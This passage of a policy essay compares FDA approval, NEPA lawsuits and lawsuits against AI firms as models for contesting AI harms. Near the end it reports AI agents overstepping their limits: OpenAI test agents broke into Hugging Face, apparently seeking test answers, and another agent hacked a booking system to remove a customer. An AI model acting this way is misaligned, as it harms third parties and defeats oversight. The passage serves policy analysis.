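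Research on faster reviews is also mixed. From 1992, fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers, and decisions came sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Both findings can be true if more staff improve reviews but deadlines make some of them worse.

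The right balance also depends on the illness. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from each error in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They concluded that the usual standard of proof is too strict for deadly diseases without good treatments, such as pancreatic cancer, and may be too lax for milder ones.

#### Accelerated approval

The AIDS epidemic made the victims of slow drug approval visible. In the late 1980s, people with HIV who knew that they were dying and knew which drugs were in trials protested outside the FDA's headquarters. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval for serious illnesses, which lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, such as a smaller tumour, if it then tests whether patients live longer or feel better.

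The compromise relies on the FDA to act when the later evidence is bad or missing, which is when the agency's power is weakest. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but Makena stayed on the market until 2023. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier, and found that only 43% had shown a clear benefit for patients in later trials. Some of the others may work, but patients were taking the drugs without knowing whether they did. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval.

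### An FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, called for an approval system for AI like the FDA's for drugs (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

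Drug approval depends on a defined use, a stable product, an accepted trial method and a measurable endpoint. Software that ranks job applicants comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. It has one use, a regulator can insist on testing the version that employers will use, and an examiner can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's district and compare the scores. The AI Now Institute, a research group, convened experts on medicines and AI and concluded that the FDA's approach suits particular applications much better than the general-purpose models behind them.

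In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power, and Carson Ezell considered whether frontier models could be regulated like drugs. They doubted that simply copying drug approval would work, because the product is hard to define, its risks are poorly understood and can spread, and many companies help build and use it. But they expected approval to become more plausible with better testing methods and experience with other AI rules.

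**Defined use.** The FDA approves a drug for a named illness at a stated dose. A doctor may prescribe it for something else, but that is a trained person's decision about one patient. A general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, and its developer might not make any specific claim that a regulator could test. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator look only at large-scale dangers and approve a model for a particular kind of release, such as access through a monitored service. That makes the task manageable, but the regulator still needs a list of those dangers, and *Certified Safe* counts the difficulty of making a complete one among the most serious obstacles.

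**Stable product.** A tablet has the same composition in its tenth year on sale as in its first, but developers retrain and update AI models. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) points out that a system's behaviour can also change when the data or the setting does, but says that researchers can still measure its effects. A regulator could approve one fixed version and treat a large change as a new product. It would then have to make sure that the company was using the approved version. A developer could submit one model and release another, much as Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that cut emissions during official tests but not on the road.

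Medicines have an accepted trial method. The Vioxx trial worked because heart attacks are common, one patient's heart attack does not cause another's, and researchers could count them in two groups. Nobody can run such a trial to find out whether an AI model will cause blackouts. An examiner can send the model dangerous requests, but would need about three million without a failure to be 95% confident that it gives harmful help less than once in a million requests. Even then, the result would apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

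Defenders of approval point to aircraft. The US aviation authority divides safety into thousands of requirements and has manufacturers test parts and prototypes against them. This shows that approval can work without clinical trials, but engineers understand how a wing breaks far better than anyone understands why a model gives a dangerous answer.

Tests can still be informative before the science is complete. IT之家 reported that by the time Hinton spoke, OpenAI had held back its latest model after its own tests raised doubts about whether the model followed users' instructions and stayed within its permissions.

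**Measurable endpoint.** A regulator could test a model before release by comparing how far volunteers get in attacking a simulated power grid with and without the model's help. This is a surrogate endpoint, standing in for the number of attacks on real grids, which a test before release can't measure. Like all surrogates, it may mislead, since success in a simulation may be a poor guide to what real attackers can do.

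#### Did the law or the science come first?

Defenders have a historical reply to several of these objections. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the streptomycin trial, which many historians regard as the first modern randomised trial. A demand for evidence can therefore come before a good way of producing it. This is a strong argument for requiring developers to test their models and publish the results. It is a weaker argument for banning sales until the tests are conclusive, because the 1938 law could at least rely on animal tests that would have detected Massengill's poison.

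The threat of refusal may also work well on frontier developers. A drug company behaves well partly because it will need the FDA's approval for its next drug. *Certified Safe* expects the same of AI companies, which must keep releasing new models because their best ones soon fall behind their rivals'. For small companies, the cost of approval matters more. If approval cost anywhere near Hinton's billion dollars, most makers of hiring software would stay out of the market. The public would then miss out on products it never saw, much as Peltzman feared with drugs.

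AI models need checks earlier than the FDA's main one, which comes before a drug is sold. A drug that stays in the company's laboratory harms nobody outside it, but thieves can copy a finished model, and its developer can use it internally, before it goes on sale. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for official permission before training begins, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate approvals for training a model, publishing it and selling access to it.

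Drug-style testing thus fits hiring software best. For attacks on the power grid, an authority could copy the FDA's burden of proof and its power to refuse approval, but it would need different tests. AI Now suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole banking system. By July 2026 the American debate was also turning to finance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its model, however, was FINRA, the body through which stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

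## Who may contest the official review: environmental impact assessment

David Graham complained that the office that had approved Vioxx also decided whether to act against it. Patients could sue Merck, but they had little chance of contesting the approval. Environmental law gives outsiders more power over the authority. An agency screens a project by studying the harm it might do and publishes the study, and people who think the study is poor can take the agency to court.

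Many countries have modelled such laws on the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970.

### From proposal to lawsuit

Suppose a company wants to build a solar farm on federal land in Nevada. NEPA applies because a federal agency has to approve the project. It would also apply if the government built or paid for the farm, but usually not if the farm stood on private land and needed no federal permit.

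The agency first decides how closely to study a proposed action. It keeps a list of routine actions, such as repairing a trail, that are excluded from study because they normally do no significant harm. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) cites an official estimate that these exclusions make up about 95% of NEPA reviews. If the agency is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a short environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write a full environmental impact statement. Fewer than 1% of reviews are full statements.

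For a full statement, the agency publishes a draft that compares the solar farm with alternatives, such as a smaller farm or another site. Anyone may comment, including people who would lack standing to sue. The agency answers the comments in a final statement and then publishes its decision.

Opponents can then sue the agency. NEPA does not mention lawsuits, and according to Bennon and Wilson, nobody in Congress discussed having courts review these studies. Judges took on that role themselves. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), an appeals court rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for its reviews and said that courts would examine an agency's procedure carefully but leave the final choice to the agency.

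NEPA requires an agency to study environmental harm but does not forbid it. The agency may find that the solar farm will destroy a rare tortoise's habitat and still approve the farm, unless another law prevents this. An opponent who thinks the decision is wrong therefore has to argue that the study left something out. Agencies respond by studying everything a judge might ask about, which officials call "litigation proofing". Most of the impact statements that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 had fewer than 15 pages. Between 2013 and 2018, the average final statement had 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices.

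### How organisations become challengers

Hardly anyone has enough at stake in a remote forest to pay for a lawsuit, and the wildlife there cannot sue. Environmental organisations get around this by collecting small sums from many supporters and employing lawyers and biologists to read draft reviews.

Challengers still need standing. An organisation can generally sue if one of its members has suffered an injury in fact, even a small one such as a spoiled walk. The Sierra Club lost its 1972 case because it had not alleged such an injury. It then amended its complaint to say that its members hiked in the valley where Disney planned a ski resort, and the case continued. An organisation that sues this way can contribute expertise, money and persistence that a single hiker would lack.

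Organisations bring most of the cases. The Council on Environmental Quality's official *2013 NEPA Litigation Survey* recorded 96 new cases that year. Public interest groups brought 65 of them, individuals and citizens' associations 10, business groups 6, local governments 2 and an Indian tribe 1. The other 12 had plaintiffs of several types.

### Who wins, and how long it takes

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster approval of infrastructure, has published two studies of these lawsuits. *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) covers appeals court cases, and *The Procedural Hangover* (2025) adds cases from the lower courts. Bennon and Wilson started from projects instead of lawsuits, so they could calculate how often opponents sue.

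| | Breakthrough Institute, 2024 | Breakthrough Institute, 2025 | Bennon and Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 387 appeals court cases, 2013–2022 | More than 1,400 cases in trial and appeals courts | 355 energy and transport projects with a final statement, 2010–2018 |
| Who sued | Non-profit groups in 72% of cases | Non-profit groups in 75% of rulings | Not reported |
| Result | Agencies won about 80% | Courts found a flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of rulings | Not reported; opponents sued over 28% of projects |
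| Time | 4.2 years on average from published review to end of appeal | Median of 1 year 7 months in court | Not measured for lawsuits |
| Left out | Cases that ended in the trial court | Many settled and unreported cases; projects nobody sued over | Shorter reviews; projects abandoned before the final statement |

The rate of lawsuits depends heavily on what researchers count. Bennon and Wilson's 28% applies to large projects with a full environmental impact statement. An earlier estimate they cite, about one in 450, covers every kind of NEPA decision, but most of those were routine exclusions that hardly anybody would contest.

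The 4.2 years includes the months before anyone sued, and a project can often continue during the case unless a judge orders it to stop, so the figure doesn't measure the delay that a lawsuit causes. Official surveys from 2001 to 2013 recorded an average of 115 lawsuits and 32 orders to stop a project each year. Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out on the blog Legal Planet that a sample of appeals also overstates the usual length of a case, since cases that end in the trial court tend to be shorter. But a lender may refuse to finance a project during a lawsuit, even if no judge has stopped it.

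An 80% win rate for agencies also doesn't show that most lawsuits lack merit. Suppose opponents file 100 lawsuits, and agencies settle the 30 in which their reviews were worst. If the agencies then win 80% of the other 70, their opponents have gained something in 44 of the 100 cases. Biber also argues in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025) that the threat of a lawsuit may change projects that nobody takes to court, for better or worse, and that a study of lawsuits cannot measure this.

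### When a few opponents delay a widely shared benefit

Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 64% of solar projects but only 26% of new highways. Solar power helps limit climate change, but a solar farm changes a particular piece of desert, and the people who sue are those who care about that desert. As Bennon and Wilson observe, a court considers only whether the agency studied the plaintiff's complaint properly. It does not weigh that complaint against the project's benefits elsewhere.

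The two sides can be unequal. Suppose a power line would save five million homes $10 a year each and reduce the value of 200 houses along its route by $50,000 each. The owners of those houses would lose $10 million in total and could easily afford a lawyer. A three-year delay would cost the electricity customers $150 million in total but no more than $30 each, so few would even write to the agency.

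Opponents can also use the threat of delay to bargain. Hoping to avoid lawsuits, planners of Boston's "Big Dig" road tunnels signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset the project's effects, which accounted for half the project's cost. Some of that money surely paid for real improvements, but groups could also demand things that had little to do with the damage.

The Breakthrough Institute's main example of harmful delay is the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and burn undergrowth on about 7,000 acres of Californian forest to reduce wildfire risk. The US Forest Service finished its review in 2012, and an environmental group sued the following year to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a court found the review inadequate and stopped the project. The Forest Service corrected the review, the court lifted its order in March 2018, and the agency won the appeal in 2019. In 2020 a wildfire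 burned the whole area before much of the work had begun.

The case is less one-sided than the Breakthrough Institute suggests. The group that sued was right about the original review, and the court's order had ended more than two years before the fire. But the court took three and a half years to find the flaw, and the Forest Service then needed about a year to correct it. A faster ruling could have protected the owls' interests and left more time to protect the forest.

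### *Seven County* and the new limits

The Supreme Court narrowed these lawsuits considerably in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after a review that ran to more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not sufficiently considered the effects of extra drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast. More than three years after the approval, construction had not begun.

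All eight justices who took part sided with the board, though three gave narrower reasons. The majority opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025), calls NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". Courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee them. The Court also said that a flawed review is not always a reason to cancel an approval.

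The result was unsurprising, since environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided (Lazarus, *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, 2025). Lower courts had often been more sympathetic, but they have become less so. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, report that agencies won 71% of appeals across 2025 and 92% of the dozen or so decided after *Seven County*. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), which also covers trial courts, puts the agencies' success rate at over 80%. When agencies lose, judges now often tell them to correct the review while the project goes ahead.

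These rates probably understate the change, because opponents no longer bring some of the cases they would lose. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) reports that environmental groups have given up arguing that reviews must cover a project's broad downstream effects on the climate.

Congress and the White House have also limited the reviews. A 2023 law gave agencies two years to complete a full statement, limited its length and let a project's sponsor sue an agency that misses the deadline. Since July 2025 sponsors have been able to halve the deadline by paying 125% of the review's expected cost. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn all its general rules for these reviews, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New NEPA Limits on the Horizon*. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and many no longer require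 a separate study of how a project's effects add to those of other projects.

### Wider access in Europe

Environmental organisations can go to court more easily in Europe. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a treaty that binds the European Union and more than 40 countries, gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. An environmental organisation that meets the requirements of national law is treated as having a sufficient interest to challenge a project that needs an impact assessment, so, unlike the Sierra Club, it does not have to show that one of its members uses the affected area.

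Governments have sometimes tried to limit this right. Sweden accepted appeals only from organisations with at least 2,000 members, until the EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that this shut out local groups. Germany let organisations rely only on rules that protected individuals, which was of little use to a group defending wildlife near a planned coal power station. The same court rejected that restriction in 2011.

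The convention also requires that going to court not be "prohibitively expensive". This matters most in countries where the loser pays both sides' costs, because without a limit an organisation with a good case could be unable to risk losing. In England and Wales, an individual who loses such a case normally pays no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs, and an organisation no more than £10,000.

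### Data centres and their neighbours

AI models run in data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and often water. Most American data centres stand on private land and need no federal approval, so NEPA seldom applies. Opponents instead use other laws or pressure local politicians. In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to annex the land for a large data centre after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer pursued the project outside the city with a cooling system that needs less water.

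The best-known dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, gets power from gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. By April 2026, at least 27 turbines were there, according to a lawsuit filed that month by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

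The lawsuit rests on the Clean Air Act, which limits pollution directly and lets citizens sue the polluter. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release some 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged figure as more than 5,000 tons. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. The penalties would go to the US Treasury, so the NAACP would gain cleaner air for its members but no money.

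The federal government tried to end the case, arguing that enforcing federal law is its job and that this includes deciding not to enforce it. A Defense Department official added that the armed forces depend on Grok, xAI's model. On October 19, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but not end it. She found that Congress lets officials block a citizen's lawsuit only by bringing their own and pursuing it diligently (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Officials had not brought one. Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP, again asserting a right to end the case.

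On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that she also confirmed that the NAACP has standing under the Act. She had not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. By then, 15 months had passed since the regulator's exemption, so even a successful challenge would come after people had breathed a good deal of the pollution.

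The turbines also emit carbon dioxide, about two million tons a year if all of them ran constantly at full power. That is less than one ten-thousandth of the world's emissions, and it affects people in Bangladesh as much as people in Southaven. The NAACP's case may reduce these emissions, since an order to switch off the turbines would stop the carbon dioxide along with the smog. But if xAI fitted filters that removed only the nitrogen oxides, the neighbours could be satisfied while the turbines kept emitting carbon dioxide.

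### What an AI regulator could copy

Suppose an authority had to publish an assessment of each frontier model before release, and independent groups could contest it in court. If the authority had never tested whether the model helps with attacks on power grids, a group could point this out, and a judge could order the test without having to decide how dangerous the model is. This would guard against an authority that was careless or too close to the industry, as long as the authority did not keep too much of the assessment secret.

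Companies and officials might also do what American agencies did and write 1,700-page assessments that protect them in court but tell the public little. A judge who checks only for gaps would encourage this. It would be better to give the authority a short list of dangers to assess and let it decide, within reason, how to test for each.

Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than it is for railways. NEPA appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's sample typically took 4.2 years, by which time a frontier model would be long out of date. A strict filing deadline would be a small burden on challengers, because most already act quickly. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found that opponents of renewable energy filed 22 of 27 federal cases within 120 days of the decision. But the court would need a deadline too, since the Smokey case spent years waiting for a judge.

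The remedy should depend on whether the harm is reversible. If an authority overlooked bias in hiring software, employers could keep using it for a few weeks while the authority corrected its assessment, and rejected applicants could have their applications reconsidered. Correcting the assessment after release would not work for a model whose developer plans to let anyone download it, because nobody can recall the copies. A court would have to hear a challenge to its assessment before release, and a group seeking a longer delay should have to show a specific and serious gap in the assessment.

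## AI harms that injured parties already contest

Authors, newspapers, bereaved parents, job applicants and a radio host have sued AI companies since 2023. Unlike Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI over dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, they sued over things that had already happened to them. Their cases show which of the seven questions stop real claimants.

### Copyright

Copyright owners are nearly ideal challengers. In August 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. They could find out about the copying because *The Atlantic* had published a searchable list of the books in a pirated collection that AI companies used.

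An author whose book is copied may lose little that a court could measure. American copyright law addresses this by letting the owner of a registered work claim at least $750 without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. The authors also brought a class action, which spread the cost of the case.

In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Owners of the roughly 482,000 books in the case could in theory have won between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Owners had claimed 91% of the books by the time another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

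Few class actions get such a high response. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, which probably helped because the lawyers had a list of owners to notify, as the British trade mark office does. Owners of unregistered books get nothing. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. The settlement's administrators planned to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in late November 2026.

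*The New York Times* has been waiting for a decision since December 2023, when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft after getting OpenAI's models to reproduce long passages of its articles almost word for word. The main question is whether training on such material is "fair use", a rule that allows some copying without permission. Alsup's answer does not bind the New York court, which is hearing this case together with about a dozen similar ones. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide the question without a trial, and that he has since accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and OpenAI is relying partly on a brief from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

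The *Times* can afford to wait, since it reported spending nearly $11 million on AI lawsuits in 2024 alone. Other copyright owners keep suing. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three cases over the training of Grok, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

### False statements about named people

People who contest false AI statements about themselves have had mixed results. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist told Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation that June. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had not believed the claim, OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and Walters could not show that the company had been careless. He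 also conceded that the statement had caused him no loss.

The American activist Robby Starbuck did better against Meta. He learned from a screenshot posted by a motorcycle dealer in August 2024 that Meta's chatbot was falsely linking him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He complained to the company, sued for more than $5 million in April 2025 when the false claims continued, and settled in August 2025. Meta took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, which gave him influence over the product. Because the case settled, there was no ruling for other people whom the chatbot might defame to rely on.

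Threatening to sue can be enough to get an AI system's error corrected. ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Hood's lawyers threatened to sue in 2023, and he dropped the matter after OpenAI corrected the error. By late 2024 ChatGPT would not generate the name "Brian Hood", which protected the mayor but did not help anyone else with that name.

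All three men found out because somebody else saw the text first and made it known. If a landlord reads a false statement in a private chat and rejects a tenant without saying why, the tenant may never learn of the statement. The accountant's "yes" on notice therefore applies only when somebody who sees the statement is willing to pass it on.

### Deaths and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell, had died by suicide that February. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. In both cases, conversations on the boys' phones led their parents to blame a chatbot. The parents alleged defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

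These parents may sue to protect other children even if they expect to lose money, so the earlier calculation of whether a lawsuit pays does not describe them well. They also have better evidence than the Vioxx patients did, because a chat log records exactly what the chatbot generated.

The chat log does not show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI argued in response to the Raines that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

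Many more people have sued since. They include a California man who says ChatGPT fueled his bipolar delusions and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, and a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. In one week of October 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases against OpenAI, on top of a dozen earlier ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a coordinated proceeding in California now covers many of these cases.

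That same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. They are public authorities, not injured parties. They mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public with unfounded safety claims, which they can argue without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### Product, service or speech

Private claimants in the death cases have a harder task, and how hard it is depends on how a court classifies a chatbot.

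If a chatbot is a product, its maker can be liable for a defective design. In many states a claimant can prove the defect by showing that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. If the chatbot is a service, the claimant normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. If the complaint is really about speech, the US Constitution's protection of free expression may defeat it.

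Courts were deciding whether product liability covers published information long before AI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so product liability did not apply. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

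A chatbot has features of both. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case ruled that the Character.AI app was a product for her claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A missing age check is one such defect. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed either ruling, and other judges are free to disagree.

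The distinction becomes hard to draw when the alleged defect works through words. If a developer trains a chatbot to sound affectionate so that lonely users keep talking, a claimant will call this a dangerous design, while the developer can reply that novelists and preachers also choose words to hold people's attention. Claimants probably have a stronger case over features that a company could change without deciding which ideas its chatbot may express, such as age checks, parental alerts or a limit on how long a child can chat.

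Some claimants prefer to treat the chatbot as a service. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by drawing up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If a court accepts the comparison to a doctor, it could judge ChatGPT's advice by what a competent doctor would have said, which is a much clearer standard than any that exists for chatbots.

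The lack of such a standard is a problem for negligence claims. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo said courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove careless testing or monitoring, and the norms for both are still emerging. Anat Lior, also a law professor, was more optimistic in the same article. She said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A disturbing chat log might support a similar inference.

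Legislators can themselves decide whether AI systems count as products. An EU directive that applies from December 9, 2026, defines software as a product, and the proposed AI LEAD Act would do the same for AI systems in the United States.

Whether a court classifies the output as speech matters less in the other disputes. Copyright cases depend on whether there was copying, and a defamation claimant wants the court to treat the output as speech, because the claim requires a false statement of fact.

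### Hiring

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley was unusually well placed to bring a challenge because he had applied for so many jobs. Someone who sends five applications would be unlikely to notice a pattern, and even Mobley's experience was clearer evidence of automation than of bias.

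Discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She later allowed applicants aged 40 or over to be told about the age claim, and more than 15,000 joined it. In June 2026 the court also let Mobley's side continue with its claims under California law (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

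In November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had handed over did not include it. Applicants also reported the same results, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on one of the disputed features (112 employers had, and nearly 500 had not).

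These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear them in March 2027. But if the last one is accurate, it confirms that an applicant can learn little from a rejection. Even a lawsuit with 15,000 claimants has not settled who was scored. Mobley's case is therefore weak evidence that applicants can police hiring software, and weaker evidence that they can find discrimination nobody has noticed.

### When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems

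In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face seemed very well placed to challenge OpenAI. It knew what had happened and who was responsible, it had standing, and OpenAI could afford to pay. But instead of suing, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence work, as TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* describes. A court would have been unlikely to order OpenAI to provide the computing power. Hugging Face may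 also have been reluctant to fight a leading company in its own industry. The stake question should therefore cover what a challenger would lose by making an enemy of the defendant, as well as its legal costs.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit group of lawyers, sued OpenAI on September 29 over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED it sued because the "obvious potential plaintiff" was doing nothing. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it seeks an order against further unauthorised access but no damages (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026)). OpenAI says the case has no merit.

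LASST has an advantage on the merits, because a California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Its standing to sue is less certain. LASST cites as its injury the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief officials and the public about the attack. In 2023 California's highest court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the state's Unfair Competition Law, on which LASST relies. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing", so a federal court would probably be less receptive.

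California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the same attack on November 16. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that Bonta had singled the company out (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta can seek civil penalties of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, so his requests for a court order and the surrender of profits matter far more.

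In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. If agents reached outside systems in any of the others, the owners of those systems may not know that OpenAI was responsible.

Some people harmed by AI agents will have too little at stake to sue, even if they know about the harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, who would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over a place in one class.

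### What the lawsuits achieved

| Case | Filed | Position in early December 2026 | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Final approval of the settlement after 23 months | Must destroy the pirated files, but need not withdraw any model |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | No ruling on fair use after 35 months | OpenAI said it was working to stop models repeating articles |
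| *Walters v. OpenAI* | June 2023 | OpenAI won after 23 months | No change ordered |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | April 2025 | Settled after about 3 months | Meta took advice from Starbuck on bias |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | October 2024 | Companies agreed to settle after about 15 months | Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and later cases | From August 2025 | Many are in one coordinated proceeding | OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025 |
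| *Mobley v. Workday* | February 2023 | Hearing on group claims due four years after filing | No change ordered |
| *LASST v. OpenAI* | September 2026 | Recently filed | OpenAI had already tightened its testing |

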